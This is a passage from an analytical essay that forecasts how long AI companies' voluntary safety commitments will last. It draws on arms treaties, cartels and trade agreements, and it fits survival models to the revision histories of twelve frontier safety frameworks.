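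In one example, two countries each have tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Each gains by cheating while the other complies. The threat of suspending the deal for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Even the threat of ending cooperation permanently can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent.

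The historical record fits this argument fairly well. The United States and the Soviet Union largely kept to SALT II, but its limits would have let their nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. Japan built a cruiser 20 per cent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. The INF Treaty is a partial exception, since it abolished a class of missiles without formal enforcement and still lasted 31 years. Downs and colleagues accept that it was deeper than SALT, but doubt that it was as deep as it looks. They measure depth against what states would have done without the treaty, and the Soviet system soon disappeared.

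*Depth versus rigidity in the design of international trade agreements* argues that deeper (more demanding) agreements are less stable and less likely to get full compliance. Rigid agreements get fuller compliance but are also less stable, so deeper agreements should tend to be flexible. *The politics of trade agreement design* (Baccini, Dür and Elsig, 2015) found this pattern in preferential trade agreements, with two qualifications. Competitor clauses in AI safety frameworks also fit the pattern, because companies attached them to their most demanding promises.

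Anthropic's policy shows a trade-off between how demanding a commitment is and how long it lasts. Its promise to pause, the most demanding part, lasted 29 months, while its reporting duties have grown. The 2023 White House commitments have lasted longer, but they mostly covered things the leading companies were willing to do. If we counted only how many commitments survived, a company could improve its record by promising less.

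### Whether a promise should last

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it has predicted the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it hasn't. For instance, the old policy directed much of Anthropic's security work towards preventing the theft of model weights, and Karnofsky worries that this drew effort away from less glamorous improvements that would have protected against many threats. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, so that it is "hard to change good policies for bad reasons" but not hard to change every policy.

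The case for reliability is that other people act on promises. A government may put off a law because companies have promised to restrain themselves, or a researcher may take a job because of a company's safety policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how much Anthropic benefited from people's reactions to commitments it later abandoned. If a company can drop a promise whenever it decides the promise was a mistake, others can rely on that promise only as far as they trust the company's judgement, even though they need it most when the company has the most to gain from changing its mind.

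Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak than they would otherwise have been. He thinks it worked because falling short would have been embarrassing, and that this did not require an ironclad commitment. But if a company can revise a promise without embarrassment, it can do so whenever it is about to miss a target. A promise therefore has to be somewhat hard to change to have the effect he values.

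### Designs that allow revision

Fixed terms can make a commitment both flexible and reliable. Koremenos describes the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas for a limited period. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries expected their production to grow, so permanent quotas would have been very hard to agree on. Governments changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39 to 31 per cent. Each agreement ended, but the cooperation continued for about 25 years. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* finds that states generally use fixed terms more when the future is uncertain. An AI company could promise to leave a safeguard unchanged for a year and then renew or revise it.

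The best length for a commitment also depends on how many parties have joined. A Belfer Center brief on climate treaties favours commitments that last indefinitely unless every signatory agrees to a change, but only if all countries sign. For a small group, it favours a short term, because others may join later. By that reasoning, the White House accord should have a short term, since only six companies have signed it.

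A notice period gives others time to respond before a promise ends. Six months' notice, as in the ABM and INF treaties, would have kept Anthropic's pause commitment in force until late August 2026. By then its July models had plausibly crossed the threshold for automated research, so the company might have had to choose between pausing and using its competitor clause. A determined party can still leave after giving notice, as happened with both treaties.

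Outside approval of changes is stronger, because someone with less to gain decides whether a change is a correction or a retreat. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, no forum currently exists in which AI laboratories must justify their safety decisions. The NIH's advisory committee, which refused to make the DNA rules voluntary, is a useful precedent because it included members from outside biology. It is hard to find reviewers who understand the technology, can decide quickly and do not depend on the company.

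Publishing reasons is less demanding, and California already requires it for material changes, but *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) shows why this is not enough. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive safety frameworks and compared the changes with each company's own account of them. For 64 per cent of material changes, the account did not reveal that the commitment had changed in the direction it did. Companies failed to identify 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. The overall figure falls to 30 per cent if naming the general subject counts as disclosure.

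Zhu also found that three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The study counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, which raises that share somewhat. A language model did the first round of coding, and no other person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every change as well as explain it. Anthropic comes closest, since it has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its policy from version 2.2 onwards. Zhu found five material changes among the 61 commitments in version 3.1, although that revision looked neutral overall. The comparison marks all five, but Anthropic's written summaries did not clearly identify two of them.

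### How AI differs from the older cases

Few companies develop the most advanced AI, but that may not make their commitments last longer. In theory, restraint is easier to sustain among two firms than among ten, but Levenstein and Suslow found no effect of the number of members on how long cartels lasted, and they note that every earlier study of this kind had the same result. Each departure also matters more when there are few signatories.

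AI also changes faster than the conditions behind most older agreements. The shifts in power that made alliances vulnerable usually take years, but the leading American AI companies are so closely matched that their ranking could change before a pledge's first review.

AI companies have much more money at stake than participants in most voluntary programmes, because a company that pauses for a long time could lose its lead. Cartel members also had a great deal of money at stake, but they earned it by exercising restraint.

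No older case combines all these conditions. The arms treaties had high stakes, but the two governments could watch each other by satellite. The DNA moratorium covered a fast-moving science, but it came before there was much commercial pressure. Most of these differences suggest that demanding AI promises will end sooner than the older cases imply, so averaging the cases would not cancel the differences out. Government support and public attention could make the promises last longer.

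AI promises are also mostly untested. Over half of the safety frameworks that companies had published or announced by late 2025 dated from that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that during 2025 several developers announced early warnings from new models, or could not rule out that further tests would show a threshold had been crossed. But a warning tests a promise only if the required response is expensive, and very few companies have publicly had to choose between an expensive response and breaking a promise. OpenAI did when it held back Astra, and Anthropic did when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude, but two cases are far too few to test any feature in the table.

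## A worked forecast for today's AI commitments

A forecast of how long AI commitments will last should start from promises that were not chosen for having failed. The nine company pledges compared earlier don't meet that standard. AI Lab Watch had a broader list, but it invited readers to suggest notable commitments it had missed, so its contents may depend on what caught people's attention. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the site, stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

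The index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* has a clearer rule for which companies to include. In December 2025, it listed every company that had joined the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework, regardless of what had happened to the framework since. The resulting sample of twelve excludes the eight signatories that had published nothing METR counted as a framework, so the forecast applies only to promises that companies have put in writing.

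### The twelve frameworks

A framework counts as ended here when the company first lowers one of its requirements, even if it raises others at the same time. Observation stops in December 2025 for all twelve frameworks, the last month in which one source covers them all. METR's index lists an update date for only four, so the other eight had apparently not changed.

| Framework | Published | First weakening | Months | Status |
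|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | October 2024 | 13 | Ended |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | 16 | Ended |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February 2025 | 9 | Ended |
| Magic | Mid-2024 | None by December 2025 | About 17 | Censored |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | None by December 2025 | About 17 | Censored |
| Amazon | February 2025 | None by December 2025 | 10 | Censored |
| Cohere | By February 2025 | None by December 2025 | About 10 | Censored |
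| G42 | By February 2025 | None by December 2025 | About 10 | Censored |
| Meta | February 2025 | None by December 2025 | 10 | Censored |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | None by December 2025 | 10 | Censored |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | 6 | Ended |
| Nvidia | By spring 2025 | None by December 2025 | About 8 | Censored |

Meta weakened its framework during the following six months, but Meta still counts as a survivor here. Including that change without checking what the other companies did in the same months would bring back the bias the sample was meant to avoid.

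All four companies that had revised their frameworks had lowered at least one requirement. The other eight frameworks kept their requirements because their companies had not revised them, and some may have contained little to weaken. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting every leading practice among its peers would score 54 per cent on their criteria, three times the median score.

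The Kaplan-Meier estimate for the twelve is as follows.

| Month | In force just before | Ended | Share getting through | Estimate of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.83 |
| 13 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.41 |

The median lifetime is 16 months, but only four frameworks had been observed for more than ten months without weakening. The 95 per cent interval around the curve's final estimate runs from 6 to 75 per cent. The curve contains no information beyond month 17, so any longer forecast has to assume something about the hazard. Four pledges ended in 136 pledge-months. If the hazard were constant, it would be 2.9 per cent a month, with a half-life of about two years.

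### From a count of endings to a probability

Four endings are too few to estimate the hazard precisely, so a forecast should average over the values it might have. A gamma distribution makes this easy. Choosing its two parameters, $a$ and $b$, is equivalent to assuming that $a$ endings have already been seen in $b$ pledge-months. After $d$ real endings in $T$ pledge-months, the parameters become $a+d$ and $b+T$.

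The weight on each possible hazard $h$ is then proportional to $h^{a+d-1}e^{-(b+T)h}$. If the hazard is $h$, the chance of surviving another $t$ months is $e^{-ht}$. Multiplying the two gives a curve of the same form, with $b+T+t$ in place of $b+T$. The area under such a curve is proportional to $(b+T)^{-(a+d)}$ before the multiplication and $(b+T+t)^{-(a+d)}$ after it. Dividing the second by the first gives the average chance of survival:

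$$P(\text{survive } t \text{ more months}) = \left(\frac{b+T}{b+T+t}\right)^{a+d}.$$

Over long periods, this survival probability is higher than it would be under a constant hazard with the same average, because each month of survival is evidence that the hazard is low. *Hazard and Survival* gives a medical example. In a group of patients, half have tumours with a 1 per cent chance of progressing each year, and half have tumours with a 3 per cent chance. If a patient's tumour has not progressed after a year, the odds that it is the lower-risk kind rise from 1:1 to 99:97. The expected rate for the next year therefore falls slightly below 2 per cent. The shift would be much larger if the two rates were further apart.

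When $a+d=1$ and $b=0$, the formula becomes

$$P = \frac{T}{T+t}.$$

Setting $t=T$ gives one half, so a promise that has lasted for some time has an even chance of lasting as long again. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, reach the same result from Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of an event from past trials. In their example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years. Laplace's rule puts the chance of another quiet decade at 67 per cent if each trial is a decade and 52 per cent if each trial is a year, although the evidence is the same. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50 per cent.

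Sevilla and Erdil get a usable answer by adding one imaginary event to the record, and they warn that this makes the rule pessimistic when the record is short. For example, the White House accord is just over two months old, so the rule gives it only a 15 per cent chance of surviving another year. The rule would have given the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the same chance at that age, and the treaty has lasted more than half a century.

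### What treaties and cartels add

The older records can supply priors in place of the missing experience. Each prior counts as a single ending ($a=1$), with $b$ chosen to match the historical hazard. For instance, Harrington and Wei's best estimate is that 17 per cent of cartels end each year, which corresponds to one ending in 64 months. The table below shows the chance that a framework is not weakened, before and after adding the four endings in 136 pledge-months.

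| Prior | $b$ in months | One year, before | One year, after | Three years, before | Three years, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No historical rate | 0 | | 66% | | 31% |
| Cartels | 64 | 84% | 75% | 64% | 44% |
| Military alliances | 260 | 96% | 86% | 88% | 65% |
| American international agreements | 1,000 | 99% | 95% | 97% | 86% |

The three-year forecast ranges from 31 to 86 per cent depending on the prior, so the AI data alone cannot settle it, but they can show which priors are plausible. At the hazard rate for American agreements, the expected number of endings in 136 months is 0.14, and the chance of seeing four or more is below one in 50,000. That chance is about one in 500 at the alliance rate and about one in six at the cartel rate. Of the three priors, only the cartel prior is reasonably consistent with the data.

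This comparison with treaties is somewhat unfair because Nyarko's count records when an agreement disappears but not whether it was weakened before then. For a framework, the closest equivalent to disappearance is full withdrawal. No company in the sample had withdrawn its framework by December 2025, so the twelve together give 172 pledge-months without a withdrawal. That record fits the treaty rate well. With the cartel prior, a framework has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding withdrawal for one year and an 87 per cent chance for three. All the forecasts below use the cartel prior, which is cautious for predicting whether a company will fully withdraw a promise.

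### Counting in capability doublings

AI progress may be a better measure of a commitment's lifespan than months, since a year of fast progress should test if-then commitments more than a year of slow progress. One way to measure that progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and about every 131 days since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November. At 131 days per doubling, the 136 pledge-months in the sample contain about 32 doublings, or eight per ending. Eight doublings now take about 28 months, compared with 34 months per ending in the original count. Measuring time in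 doublings instead of months therefore raises the monthly hazard by a factor of about 1.2. With the cartel prior, the chance that a commitment is not weakened falls from 75 to 71 per cent over one year and from 44 to 38 per cent over three.

Progress could speed up further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as showing no bottleneck that would prevent this. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If the doubling time halved again, the chances would be 51 per cent over one year and 17 per cent over three.

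The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a LessWrong user, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is a good reason to count doublings rather than predict that a promise will end when models reach, say, a 100-hour horizon.

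However, some doublings may represent less progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. So moving from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models reached a horizon of about an hour only in March 2025, so some of the doublings in the sample probably fell in the easier range. If so, the frameworks weakened after less real progress than the number of doublings suggests, and the adjustment of 1.2 is too small.

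### Five forecasts

The forecasts run from 5 December 2026 to the same date in 2027 and 2029. A commitment survives if it meets the following condition for the whole forecast period. A legal duty to do the same thing also counts as survival.

- **Publishing a framework:** a given leading developer still has a public framework for catastrophic risks.
- **ASL-3 protections:** Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and has not openly suspended them.
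- **Outside audits:** a given signatory of the White House accord hires an independent auditor and keeps one in the role that the accord describes.
- **Testing before release:** a given leading developer still promises to test its most capable models for dangerous abilities before release, and has not openly released one untested.
- **Conditional support for a pause:** a given company that has endorsed the option of a joint pause, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, has not publicly taken this back.

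Multiplying a hazard by $m$ has the same effect as multiplying the time ahead by $m$, so each adjustment can be made by replacing $t$ with $mt$ in the formula. The adjustment of 1.2 for faster progress comes from the calculation above. The others are judgements, and readers who disagree can substitute their own numbers.

The forecast for commitments to publish a framework starts from a record of no withdrawals in 172 pledge-months. State laws now require the largest developers to publish a framework, which should reduce the hazard of withdrawal to about 30% of its former level.

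The other four forecasts start from the record of weakening, adjusted for faster progress, and share two judgements. The first raises the hazard by half because leading developers face more competition than most companies in the sample. The second halves it because the sample counts the weakening of any part of a framework, and a single promise is less likely to be weakened than at least one part of a framework. Together, the three adjustments multiply the hazard by 0.9. A final judgement differs by commitment.

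| Commitment | Further judgement | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 protections | Two-thirds, because Anthropic has already built them | 0.6 |
| Outside audits | Four-thirds, because an audit could delay a release and the accord has no penalties | 1.2 |
| Testing before release | Two-fifths, because companies want the results for their own reasons | 0.36 |
| Conditional support for a pause | One-half, because it costs little until others join | 0.45 |

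The audits also have to begin, and the forecast assumes a 90 per cent chance that a given company hires an auditor. This is higher than the share of Seoul signatories that met the deadline for a framework (ten of twenty), because the six companies in the accord did better than the rest and hiring an auditor is easier than writing a framework.

| Commitment | Survives one year | Survives three years |
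|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | 98% (96–99) | 96% (88–98) |
| ASL-3 protections | 84% (60–94) | 60% (25–84) |
| Outside audits | 64% (34–80) | 34% (7–64) |
| Testing before release | 90% (73–96) | 73% (41–90) |
| Conditional support for a pause | 88% (68–96) | 68% (34–88) |

The ranges come from dividing and multiplying the final multiplier by three. For the four forecasts based on weakening, the ranges cover the statistical uncertainty in the hazard and an error of about a factor of two in the judgements.

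For example, the ASL-3 multiplier reduces 12 months to 7.2. The prior and the sample together give five endings in 200 months, so the chance of surviving the 12 months is $(200/207.2)^5$, or 84 per cent.

The forecast for frameworks is high partly because the condition is easy to meet. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that companies keep publishing and updating frameworks, but that these "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides. A company could meet the condition for the next three years with a much less demanding document than it has now.

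The ASL-3 forecast depends on how often Anthropic revises its policy. According to the version dates in METR's *Published company policies*, four of the policy's eight revisions came after February 2026. The promise remained in all four, but frequent revision gives the company more chances to change it.

Audits have the lowest figures because nobody has yet tried them under the accord. The three-year forecast also understates the chance that a company will have some outside auditor, because the audits that Illinois will require may not match the role the accord describes. If there is a 70 per cent chance that a binding audit requirement covers the company at the end of 2029, whatever happens to the accord, the chance of some outside audit is about 80 per cent.

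The companies' own staff make it somewhat harder for them to drop their support for a pause. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatures on a public statement about the speed of AI development, lists 1,134 employees of AI companies by 28 July 2026, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. A company that reversed its position would have to explain the change to many of the people building its models. But this forecast covers only whether the support lasts, and several companies are much less likely to actually pause together.

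### Clusters and definitions

The calculation treats the four endings in the sample as independent. But all four fell between October 2024 and August 2025, and they may be linked, as the banks' departures from their climate alliance probably were. A rough correction is to count the four endings as two separate decisions and halve the observation time to match. The table compares this with other ways of counting, using the cartel prior and no other adjustments.

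| What the count includes | Endings | Pledge-months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any weakening of the twelve frameworks | 4 | 136 | 75% | 44% |
| The same, with endings grouped in pairs | 2 | 68 | 77% | 49% |
| xAI counted only from August 2025, with no breach | 3 | 134 | 79% | 51% |
| Meta's 2026 weakening, if the other seven stayed unchanged to June 2026 | 5 | 184 | 75% | 44% |
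| Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | 4 | 54 | 62% | 26% |
| Full withdrawal only | 0 | 172 | 95% | 87% |

Grouping the endings hardly changes the central estimate, but it widens the 90 per cent interval for three-year survival from 19–70 per cent to 18–80 per cent. Clustering affects the forecast for a group of companies much more than the forecast for any one of them. Each signatory of the accord has a 64 per cent chance of having kept its auditor after a year. The chance that all six have done so is 7 per cent if they decide independently and 64 per cent if they all make the same decision.

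The definition of an ending makes more difference than any statistical correction. The three-year figure moves from 87 to 44 per cent depending on whether weakening a commitment counts as ending it. Whether xAI's draft counts matters much less. The result for the five leading developers is also worrying, but it would be inconsistent of me to rely on it fully here, because the split follows the pattern of failures already visible in the data.

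 A split chosen before looking would have been stronger evidence, so the forecasts above raise the hazard for leading developers by only half.

### What forecasting platforms expected

Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events, has hosted questions about several related promises. Most of the questions concern what companies will do, so the estimates offer a different way to check the forecast.

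| Question | Opened | Forecast | Closing date and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind pause a model because they detect dangerous capabilities? | September 2023 | | End of 2024; resolved No for all three on 13 January 2025 |
| Will any of the three announce a pause of all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons? | March 2024 | 2.5%, later 0.1% | 1 January 2026 |
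| Will three or more leading laboratories jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities? | May 2023 | 0.5% in November 2025 | 31 December 2025 |
| Will any frontier model come out in 2029 without a third-party evaluation of dangerous capabilities? | January 2025 | 60% in October 2025 | January 2030; still open |

*Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) covered the first 15 months after Anthropic published its policy. Its No results don't show that any company broke a promise, because the pause commitments were conditional.

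Forecasters gave very low odds in both Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) and its *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023). Those odds applied to a period that was nearly over and would have been a poor guide to the next one. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August 2026, less than eight months after the first question closed, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. The equal-duration rule would have given a better forecast. No such pause occurred in the 27 months between September 2023 and the end of 2025, so the rule would have put the chance of one during 2026 at 12/39, or 31 per cent.

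The closest question to the forecasts here is sandman (2025), *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*. A 60 per cent chance that at least one model is released without evaluation is compatible with good behaviour by most companies. If six developers decided independently, each would need only a 14 per cent chance of skipping an evaluation to produce that figure.

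The forecast for testing before release gives each developer a 27 per cent chance of failing within three years. The chance that at least one of six developers fails is 85 per cent if they act independently and 27 per cent if they can only fail together. The Metaculus figure falls between the two. The questions differ because a company can test its own model without letting an outsider do so. The Metaculus forecast also predates the 2026 accord and the Illinois audit law.
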